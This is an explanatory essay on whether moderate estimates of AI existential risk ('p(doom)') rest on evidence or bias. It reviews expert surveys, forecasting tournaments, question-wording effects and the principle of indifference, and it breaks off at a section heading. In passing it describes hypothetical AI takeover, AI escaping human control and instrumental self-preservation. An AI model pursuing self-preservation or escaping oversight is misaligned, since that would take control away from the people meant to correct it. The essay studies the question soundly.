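# Is the balanced middle position on AI risk justified by evidence, or is it a bias?

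## What counts as a middle position on AI risk

People who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Some put the chance near zero, some put it near certainty, and many settle in between and call their position balanced. The evidence may support that position. People may also hold it because compromise feels safe, or because a survey question or news story presented the options in a way that made the middle look sensible.

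The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give a sample of public estimates, which they took from a list that the campaign group PauseAI keeps:

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and founder of AMI Labs | below 0.01% |
| "Superforecasters", people with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments | 0.38% |
| Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI | 10–20% |
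| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | 20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher and Nobel laureate | 50% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster and lead author of the scenario "AI 2027" | 70% |
| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | above 95% |

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given an even higher estimate of 99.99%, according to *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026).

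Each of these numbers is a credence, a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause a disaster of this kind. Odds express the same belief as the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 20% is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or odds of 1:4. Odds make differences near 0% and 100% easier to see. Going from 1% to 0.01% is a drop of about one percentage point, but the odds fall roughly a hundredfold, from 1:99 to 1:9,999.

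The numbers in the table are not all for the same outcome. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines "doom" as human extinction. Scribner points out that other people also include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) separates catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, from existential risks, which do not allow recovery. It counts permanent disempowerment as existential even if everybody survives.

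Estimates also cover different time periods, which are easy to misreport. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk quotes the post correctly but a few lines later gives the deadline as 2030. A shorter deadline can make an estimate much lower. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Before placing one estimate "between" two others, a reader has to check that all three refer to the same event and the same date.

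### Five things people call the middle

Even for a specific event and date, "the balanced middle" can mean at least five different things, and people often defend one with arguments that support another.

It can mean a middling credence, one well away from both 0 and 1, however the person reached it. Two people can reach the same middling credence by very different routes. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four probabilities: that AI able to outperform people at every economically valuable task arrives within the period (p₁), that it then takes over the important decisions (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), and that an AI which starts out with good goals cannot be corrected when they later go wrong (p₄). Disaster can come through bad goals at the start or through good goals that go bad, so

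p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone with no idea about any of the four probabilities might set each at 0.5, which gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. Someone else might be sure that such AI is coming, and put the chance of a takeover at 30%, the chance of bad goals at 30% and the chance that good goals prove uncorrectable at 50%. That gives 0.09 + 0.105, or about 20%. These figures are Growiec and Prettner's own illustrations, not anyone's considered view. You could not tell from the two totals which person had no idea and which had a fairly definite picture of the future.

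A middle position can also mean the midpoint between two named camps. Where it falls depends on which camps are chosen and what scale they are placed on. Growiec and Prettner describe a "middle ground", often held by economists, on which both the fear of extinction and the hope of explosive economic growth are hugely exaggerated. This view is in the middle of a scale from disaster to abundance, but near the bottom of the p(doom) scale. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor likewise contrast their view with both utopian and dystopian visions. More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) replaced the single scale with two axes, one for how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and one for how seriously they take the human and institutional bottlenecks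 that slow it down. They place themselves high on both, so their position is not a midpoint, even though they call the two views they reject extremes.

Even when opinions are placed on a single line, the midpoint depends on the units. If LeCun's figure is 0.01% and Yudkowsky's is 95%, the midpoint in percentages is 47.5%. In odds, the same figures are 1 to 9,999 and 19 to 1. Their midpoint by ratio, which is the square root of their product, is about 0.044, or a probability of roughly 4%.

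The median answer of a survey describes a group and need not describe anyone in it. Suppose nine people answer, four of them with 1%, one with 5% and four with 90%. The median is the fifth answer from the lowest, 5%, which only one person gave. The average is 41%, which nobody gave. Growiec and Prettner cite research by Field that found a similar split among AI experts, between those who view AI as a controllable tool and have a low p(doom) and those who view it as an uncontrollable agent and have a high one. A median of 5% is also fairly close to zero, so it would be odd to call it a middling credence just because it is the middle answer.

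Some people who seem to hold a middle position are suspending judgement. In a BBC interview that Harford quotes, Hinton called a figure of 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, would prefer people to give no number, arguing that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Declining to give a number is different from saying 50%, which is a definite and rather alarming claim. Someone who declines may also still lean one way. LeCun, by Scribner's account, calls any guess a wild one but thinks the disaster is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

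The last kind of middle position is a moderate policy, such as some regulation but no ban, or more money for safety research but no slowdown. A person's estimate of the risk doesn't determine which policies they can consistently support. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 2% might want strict regulation because she would not accept a one-in-fifty chance of killing everybody from any other industry. Someone else might put it at 40% and oppose the same regulation because he expects it to restrict careful developers but not reckless ones.

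Real cases are similar. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a lot to reduce even a low risk of extinction, and they note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned figures of about 10–25% while their companies keep building AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, leans toward doubting that superintelligence will soon transform the world. He also thinks that sceptics like him have no conclusive argument, and that this "should weigh heavily on collective decision making".

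### The argument to moderation

The argument to moderation is the fallacy of inferring that a view is true because it lies between two others. Someone commits it by reasoning that, because one side calls the risk negligible and the other calls disaster nearly certain, the truth must be somewhere in between. The outer views determine the answer, and people can hold those views for any reason. In the earlier comparison of LeCun and Yudkowsky, the midpoint is 47.5% when calculated in percentages and about 4% when calculated in odds. If Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, replaces Yudkowsky as spokesman for the worried side, both midpoints become 50%, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

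Believing a view because it lies between two others is a fallacy, but pointing this out does not show whether the view is true. Suppose two travellers disagree about whether the last train leaves at ten or at midnight, and a third chooses eleven just to avoid the quarrel. He has no good reason for his answer, but it is still correct if the timetable lists the train at eleven. There is a better argument for a middle position. If the people on both sides have studied the evidence carefully and independently, their beliefs may carry information about the truth. That argument needs a premise about how reliable those people are, which a view's position between two others does not supply.

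People who claim a third position often mix the two sorts of reasoning. The blog post *An AI Realist Manifesto*, from around 2023, is subtitled "Neither Doomer nor Foomer, but a third more reasonable thing". The "Doomers" are Yudkowsky and others who fear extinction. "Foomers" is the author's label for people who are eager to build, including LeCun and OpenAI's Sam Altman. The author claims "a reasonable center" and first defends it by pointing out that people have changed sides. OpenAI and Anthropic started as safety organisations and then moved toward building, while the Doomers had earlier broken away from a group of technological enthusiasts. The author argues that this movement in both directions "casts doubt on the strength of both positions". It may cast a little doubt, but people also change sides when one side is right, and their doing so isn't evidence about how AI works.

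The author then lists ten beliefs, several of them about AI. One is that a very sudden burst of self-improvement is unlikely, because running experiments takes up a growing share of AI research and replacing the human researchers would not make the experiments run faster. Another is that smaller disasters will come first and get decision-makers' attention. A third is that existing methods for inferring what people want from their behavior, which developers of self-driving cars already use, will carry over to more powerful systems. Each of these claims could be false, but if they are true, they support a lower estimate of the risk regardless of what Doomers and Foomers have written.

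The replies under the post divide in the same way. One reader doubted that a big enough warning would come before an AI able to kill everyone, which is an objection about how AI will develop. Another thought that most people working full time on AI safety already stood between the two camps. That objection is about where the centre is and has no bearing on the size of the risk.

### Bias, and how to look for it

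A bias is a systematic departure from a norm, meaning that the errors consistently lean the same way, like those of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. A single wrong guess is not a bias. The norm here is that a person's credence in a claim should rise when the evidence for it gets stronger, fall when the evidence gets weaker, and otherwise stay the same. By this definition, no credence is biased in itself, whether it is 0.01%, 20% or 95%. Any bias would lie in how the person arrived at the number and what would lead them to change it.

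Bias need not pull people toward the middle. In *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, Masley (2026) writes that he is upbeat by temperament, likes markets and technology, and is drawn to beliefs on which AI risk is low because of "the type of guy I'd be" if he held them. He thinks the same impulse would have led him to play down both world wars before they began. He also describes resisting it in early 2020, when he was teaching at a school. The spread of COVID had become too clear to ignore, and he told his students to take their belongings home every day because he was convinced the school would soon close.

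What people say may also differ from what they believe. Harford observes that people make predictions for small talk, attention or reputation as well as to inform decisions. Someone who gives a moderate estimate of AI risk at a conference could privately believe the risk is much higher or lower.

One way to test a middling estimate is to ask whether it would change if the evidence stayed the same but the person's social setting, or the range of opinions they encountered, changed. For example, they might join an office where everyone says 60%, or one where everyone says 1%. If their estimate would move toward their new colleagues' figure, something other than the evidence about AI is influencing it. The same test should apply to people with estimates of 0.01% or 95%, since their colleagues can influence them too.

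However, other people's opinions can be evidence. Growiec and Prettner's table lists Hinton at 50%, but Scribner reports a more recent figure of 10–20%. In a 2024 question session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Hinton said that his independent impression was more than 50%, but that his estimate was 10–20% after allowing for what others think. Whether he was responding to evidence or just conforming depends on whether the people who disagree with him know something he does not.

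## What surveys of AI risk report, and how the question shapes the answer

Anyone who wants to allow for other people's opinions, as Hinton did, needs to know what they are. Researchers have asked AI scientists, forecasters, safety specialists and the public how likely AI disasters are, and the median answers range from 1 in 30 million to 70%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement about AI, but much of the rest comes from who answered, which event they were judging, and whether they had to write a percentage, tick a box or fill in a fraction.

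### What AI researchers answered in 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the best-known of these surveys, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version with the same headline numbers in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

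The researchers suspected that wording would matter, so they divided respondents at random among three versions of the extinction question. Every version asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause and the deadline:

| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
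|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

In the bottom row, the median for AI destroying humanity because nobody could control it was twice as high as the median for AI advances destroying humanity by any means. The same gap had appeared in the 2022 round. The first event is one way the second could happen, so it cannot be more likely. People may find a disaster easier to believe in when the question specifies how it would happen. Psychologists call a similar error the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more probable than the plainer claim it implies.

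The choice between mean and median matters even more than the wording. Of the 1,321 people who answered the plain version, about half gave 5% or less, but a minority with very high answers pulled the average up to 16.2%. From the same answers, a journalist could accurately report that AI researchers put the risk at 5% or that they put it at 16%.

Almost all respondents also answered a different kind of question. They were told to suppose that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%.

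That is lower than one would expect. Assuming that such powerful AI exists should, if anything, raise the estimated risk, and "extremely bad" sounds at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment. The question format may partly explain the difference. Someone dividing 100% among five outcomes has to take each point given to disaster from another outcome, while someone filling in a single blank doesn't have to think about the alternatives.

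Wording changed the same researchers' answers more when the questions were about dates. Half of them gave the probability that this kind of AI would be feasible by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. Both formats describe the same beliefs, but the first group's answers put the even-odds point 34 years away and the second group's put it 17 years away. The even-odds year was 2047 when the question was about automating all "tasks" and 2116 when it was about automating all "occupations". Grace and colleagues treat these gaps as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts, including the averages.

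Earlier surveys gave somewhat different results. In a 2019 survey that Grace and colleagues review, 524 authors from two of the same conferences gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 language-technology researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That share is hard to compare with a median probability, because two people who both put the risk at 3% might disagree about whether to call it plausible.

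### Who answered and who did not

About 15% of the researchers with working email addresses replied to the 2023 survey. Critics worry that people who already feared AI were keener to take part, which would inflate the results. In the version of the question with no deadline and the broad cause, 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. If every non-respondent would have answered below 10%, the share among all the researchers would be about 7%. If every non-respondent would have answered 10% or more, it would be about 92%. Nobody expects either extreme, but ruling them out takes evidence about why people did not reply.

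In an October 2025 *FAQ* from her research group, AI Impacts, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives some evidence about who chose to respond. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so the extinction questions did not drive many people away. Only about 10% called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest, which puts a rough upper limit on the share of committed safety researchers in the sample. Some of the measurable bias lowers the survey's risk estimates, because people who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher risks.

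Grace also points out that a 15% response rate is not unusual. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median of 26%, with about 10% expected for mailing lists as long as hers, and a similar recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%. These comparisons rebut the charge of sloppiness, but they don't show that the 15% who responded resemble the 85% who didn't, since a survey with a typical response rate can still be unrepresentative.

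Her best evidence is that AI Impacts still found a median of 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about AI risk, so this is a good reason to think that worried researchers did not produce the 5%.

This result is less reassuring about the 5% figure itself. Some of these respondents said they could not remember ever thinking about smarter-than-human machines, yet as a group their answers matched their colleagues'. A small round figure is easy to write down if disaster seems unlikely but possible. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so the 5% may still be informative, but the 1,321 respondents probably did not all weigh the arguments before answering.

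The figures are also old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but Grace's October 2025 post described the results as "coming soon". A study from March 2026 still used the 2023 answers for comparison, although AI had advanced a great deal in between.

### Specialists, sceptics and a lecture audience

If many AI researchers have hardly thought about extinction, it may be better to ask people who have. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether people who know more about safety research are more concerned about AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with statements about risk and their familiarity with several ideas, including "instrumental convergence", the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate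 ones, such as self-preservation.

About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract contradicts these detailed results by giving 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Respondents who knew more tended to worry more. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

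Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some scepticism, but the connection is weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. The influence could also run the other way, with people who are already worried choosing to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme, and most of them presumably already cared about safety when they applied.

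In a small experiment, Field had participants read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were too small to distinguish from chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of what real familiarity would do, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics are calm out of ignorance. Sceptics could also attribute concern to ignorance, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

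The wording of the statements mattered here too. In the same sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to 120%, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the participants agreed with both. Those views are compatible, since a risk can deserve concern and still be overstated. But a headline reporting only the first statement would give a very different impression of what AI experts think from one reporting only the second.

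People who work full time on existential risk give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in that field and in AI safety, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

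The question did not mention AI, so these figures also include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and any other cause. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a serious possibility. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humanity deliberately hands over control to AI successors that share many of its values.

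The organisers acknowledged the obvious selection problem. Few people devote a career to reducing a risk they consider negligible, and the guest list favoured one part of the field over others. The participants know the arguments better than almost anyone, but the process that selects for this knowledge also filters out people who studied the arguments, found them weak and went to work on something else.

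People who attended a talk and two-sided discussion at Harvard in March 2026 gave an even higher figure. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports attendees' answers to a question adapted from the one that produced the 5% median among AI researchers. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. Afterwards, it was 70% among the 89 people whose before and after answers could be paired.

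Nearly the same question produced 5% in one group and about 50% in another. People who buy a seat for a discussion of human extinction are not typical. The Harvard version also specified that AI development would continue unimpeded, offered ranges instead of a blank, and came more than two years later. People who have no idea may be drawn to a range like 40–60%. Because all of these differed at once, nobody can say how much of the gap each one caused.

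### A tournament of experts and forecasters

Comparing groups is easier when they answer the same question at the same time. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. From June to October 2022, they made forecasts, explained them, argued with each other and could revise their numbers, with incentives for good forecasts and persuasive explanations.

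One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It covered extinction only, so permanent disempowerment with survivors did not count. Grace and colleagues give the medians with 95% intervals:

| Group | Median | 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10% |
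| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The intervals show how uncertain each median is given the small number of people, but not how much individuals disagreed. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero, and some people answered exactly zero. The AI experts' estimates were closer together, but even without two very low answers, they ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Quoting 0.38% as what superforecasters think hides how widely their answers varied.

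Experts and superforecasters differed proportionally more about extinction than about catastrophe in general. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance of one from any cause by 2100 at 20%, compared with 9% for the median superforecaster, a ratio of a little over two to one. For extinction from any cause, the figures were 6% and 1%, and for extinction by AI they were 3% and 0.38%, or about eight to one.

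Selection is a problem here as well. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long treated extinction from AI as a leading concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. It is also uncertain whether the superforecasters deserve more trust, because their records mostly concern short-term events, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much over months of argument.

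### Ten percent of humanity, or all of it

Since then the institute has set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every few months. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked its forecasters about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That threshold is more than 800 million deaths, which is short of extinction.

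They answered separately for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
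| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% figure assumes rapid progress and concerns a threshold far below extinction, so it is not an estimate of p(doom). Calculating a single unconditional number requires an estimate of how likely each scenario is. Averaging 2% and 10% to get 6% would give the slow and rapid scenarios equal weight and ignore the panel's moderate scenario.

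Even the probabilities of the scenarios are disputed. *Introducing LEAP*, which described earlier results, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. One reader objected that the answers behind those figures had been misreported as probabilities. If the figures are taken at face value and the risk in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the combined chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is between about 4% and 8%. This is only a rough illustration, because medians from different questions need not be consistent with each other, as one person's probabilities would be.

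Lowering the threshold of harm changes which group sounds more worried. The panel also estimated the chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were the less worried group when asked about extinction. The panels and dates differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that we shouldn't call a whole group "optimistic" or "pessimistic" about AI without naming the event.

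### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest effect of question format appeared in a survey that accompanied the 2022 tournament. The organisers asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI.

A follow-up with the same sample changed the form of the question. Participants first saw ten examples of probabilities written as "1 in X", including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X for extinction. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. Some later accounts mistakenly give 1 in 30 million as the figure for all causes.

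Five percent is 1 in 20, so the answer about all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, and the answer about AI fell by a factor of 600,000. For comparison, experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight and did not close that gap in four months of argument.

The organisers changed both the notation and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the difference in answers. Percentages are familiar from election forecasts and weather reports and draw answers toward whole numbers from 1 to 99, while people use "1 in X" to talk about lotteries. But the examples could have mattered more than the notation. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the figure for the newborn president, so many participants may have looked down the list for something that felt about as unlikely. A cleaner experiment would show some people the rare events as percentages, and show others "1 in X" alongside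 more common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

The lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. Thinking about lightning and lotteries may correct a habit of writing 5% for anything unlikely, but it may equally make people treat extinction as a kind of lottery, which it isn't. The experiment shows that at least one of the two formats, and possibly both, gives badly misleading answers.

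It is unknown whether a change of format would shift AI experts' answers as much. In the 2023 survey, describing the cause as a loss of control doubled the experts' median, and two ways of asking about dates gave answers 17 years apart. Those effects are far smaller than a factor of 750,000. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the tournament's participants would have been less affected than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but the effect on experts could still be large. If the change of format lowered an expert's 3% by a factor of only 1,000, the answer would be 1 in 33,000.

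Grace doubts that the problem is serious for her survey. She argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a researcher who thinks the chance is one in a million, but feels obliged to write a whole number, would naturally choose 0 or 1, and it is hard to see how he would get to 5. This is a reasonable point about rounding, but the college graduates' median for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and the other format still lowered it to 1 in 15 million. They probably had no settled number and made one up to suit the question, rather than rounding up a tiny number they already had in mind. Some AI researchers may do the same.

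She also argues that if examples of rare events lowered people's estimates for good, people who think about AI risk for a long time should end up with lower numbers, since they would come across such examples. In her data, their estimates are similar or somewhat higher. This comparison is weakened by selection, because people who find the risk alarming are more likely to keep thinking about it than those who decide it is negligible. As of October 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the "1 in X" effect, the original one. Giving the two formats to randomly chosen halves of a sample of AI researchers would show fairly cheaply whether the format changes their answers.

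### Why the surveys have no single middle

The midpoint between the superforecasters' and the safety leaders' estimates doesn't measure the risk of any event that either group was asked about. The superforecasters gave 0.38% for extinction by AI, while the safety leaders gave 25% for extinction or disempowerment from any cause. The midpoint is about 13% if we average the percentages and about 3% if we take the geometric mean of the odds.

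Keeping to one survey helps, but it still doesn't give her a single number. In the 2023 survey, the figure is 5%, 9%, 10%, 16% or 19%, depending on the question and on whether she uses medians or means. The median is the better guide to what a typical AI researcher thought in 2023. The mean is relevant if she wants to know how much probability the group as a whole put on disaster, in which case the minority with very high answers ought to count.

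Some conclusions hold across the different wordings. In all four of the 2023 questions about extinction-level outcomes, a majority of the researchers who responded gave a chance of at least 5%. That is good evidence against the belief that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously, and correcting that belief is one reason Grace gives for running the survey. It is much weaker evidence that the chance is about 5%, because researchers can share a belief without having a reliable way to arrive at it.

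## Does not knowing justify fifty percent?

Perhaps AI researchers have no reliable way to arrive at 5% because nobody has a reliable way to arrive at any number. Some people take this as a reason to settle in the middle. In steps, their argument runs:

1. Nobody has evidence that favours "AI will cause a permanent disaster" over "it will not", or the other way round.
2. When your evidence does not favour any of several possibilities over the others, you should have the same credence in each.
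3. The possibilities here are disaster and no disaster.
4. So your credence in disaster should be 50%.

Reasoning from ignorance leads to 50% specifically, so someone who says 20% "because nobody knows" needs a different argument. She could use Growiec and Prettner's formula, which gives about 19% when all four component probabilities are set at 50%. But then she has to explain why she assigned 50% to each component rather than to the total.

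### The principle of indifference

Philosophers call the second premise the principle of indifference. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* requires equal credence in every possible state of the world, or 1/n for each of n states. This sounds obvious for a die because we have evidence that the six faces are alike. For AI, the only basis for equal credence is a lack of evidence.

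The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference*, defends it by looking at how inaccurate a credence could turn out to be. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the credence and the truth, where 1 stands for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Someone whose credence in disaster is x loses (1 − x)² if the disaster happens and x² if it does not:

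| Credence in disaster | Loss if it does not happen | Loss if it happens | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A credence of 50% can never receive a Brier penalty above 0.25, and every other credence risks a larger one. So 50% is the only choice under the rule decision theorists call minimax, which is to make the worst case as mild as possible. Pettigrew proved that minimax also requires equal credences when there are more than two possibilities, for a broad class of accuracy measures that includes the Brier score.

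The proof is sound, but minimax is a very cautious rule. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you can either take £2 for certain or accept a bet that pays £1,000,000 if the number of stars is odd and £1 if it is even. Minimax forbids the bet because its worst outcome is £1 less than the certain £2. According to *Testing Minimax for Rational Ignorant Agents* (2017), Pettigrew gives no argument for the rule and treats the caution behind it as "normative bedrock".

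A less cautious rule gives a different answer. *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015), a blog post by Pettigrew, applies the Hurwicz criterion, which gives some weight to the best case as well as the worst. With a weight of 0.8 on the best case and 0.2 on the worst, a credence of 20% has a weighted loss of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 at 50%. By symmetry, a credence of 80% also has a loss of 0.16, and every other credence has a higher one. An ignorant person who is fairly willing to risk being wrong should therefore move away from 50%, but the rule doesn't determine the direction.

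Another objection, from Myrvold (2017) in *Learning is a Risky Business*, is that credences based on the principle make it impossible to learn from experience. If a coin that may or may not be fair is tossed three times, indifference gives each of the eight possible sequences a probability of 1/8. After two heads, the two remaining sequences, one ending in heads and one in tails, are still equally likely. Even after ninety-nine heads, the next toss would be as likely to be tails as heads. Someone who gave equal credence to every possible sequence of safe and dangerous AI systems would be no more worried after ten dangerous systems than after ten safe ones.

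Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, accepts that equal credences can have this effect and still thinks they are permissible, "however little we like the consequences". But he no longer thinks that rationality requires them, so his view does not support the claim that an ignorant person must say 50%.

### Two possibilities or four

The third premise is the weakest, because nothing about AI requires us to divide the future into disaster and no disaster. We could also divide it into four:

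- AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- It becomes powerful enough, and people keep it under control.
- It escapes control, and people regain it.
- It escapes control for good, with disastrous results.

Indifference now gives disaster a credence of 1/4. A more worried person could divide disaster into extinction, permanent loss of control and irreversible collapse of civilisation, leave everything else as a single possibility, and get 3/4, again without learning anything about AI.

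The accuracy argument can't settle which division is right. If we use the four possibilities above and measure loss by adding up their squared errors, equal credences of 1/4 have a worst-case loss of 0.75. Keeping 50% on disaster and spreading the rest evenly over the other three has a worst-case loss of 1. So 50% is the minimax credence in disaster if we start with two possibilities, but not if we start with four.

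Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, concludes that complete ignorance is not a probability distribution. A completely ignorant person has the same "ignorance degree of belief" in an outcome as in each of the parts that make it up. For example, she should give the same value, x, to a disaster before 2060, a disaster between 2060 and 2100, and a disaster at any time before 2100. But if these values were probabilities, the third would be the sum of the first two, and x + x = x only if x is zero. Norton keeps the principle of indifference and gives up the assumption that degrees of belief under ignorance must be probabilities.

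### Base rates and other things we know

People who do want a probability usually reply that we aren't completely ignorant, so the first premise is false. We know that humanity has survived every previous technology, that today's AI systems sometimes do things their developers did not intend, and that companies are spending huge sums to make them more capable. These facts don't settle the question, but they mean we know more than someone choosing between two unmarked boxes.

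The most common way to use such knowledge is to start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases. But people disagree about which cases are similar. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 post, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines one person pointing out that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity. A second person replies that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and wiped it out every time.

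Laplace's rule of succession turns such records into probabilities by adding one to the number of past occurrences and dividing by the number of cases plus two. It gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species. The midpoint, 47%, would only be the average of the results from two comparisons.

It is more useful to ask how good each comparison is. The record of inventions would not include one that wiped out humanity, however lucky we had been, because nobody would be left to record it. Most of the inventions also could not act by themselves. The evolutionary comparison is even more doubtful, because some early human species coexisted for very long periods and the fossil record does not show that each one killed off the one before. Alexander offers the example mainly to show how easily a different choice of comparison can support the opposite conclusion,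 and he says that using base rates here is "just as hard" as any other approach.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

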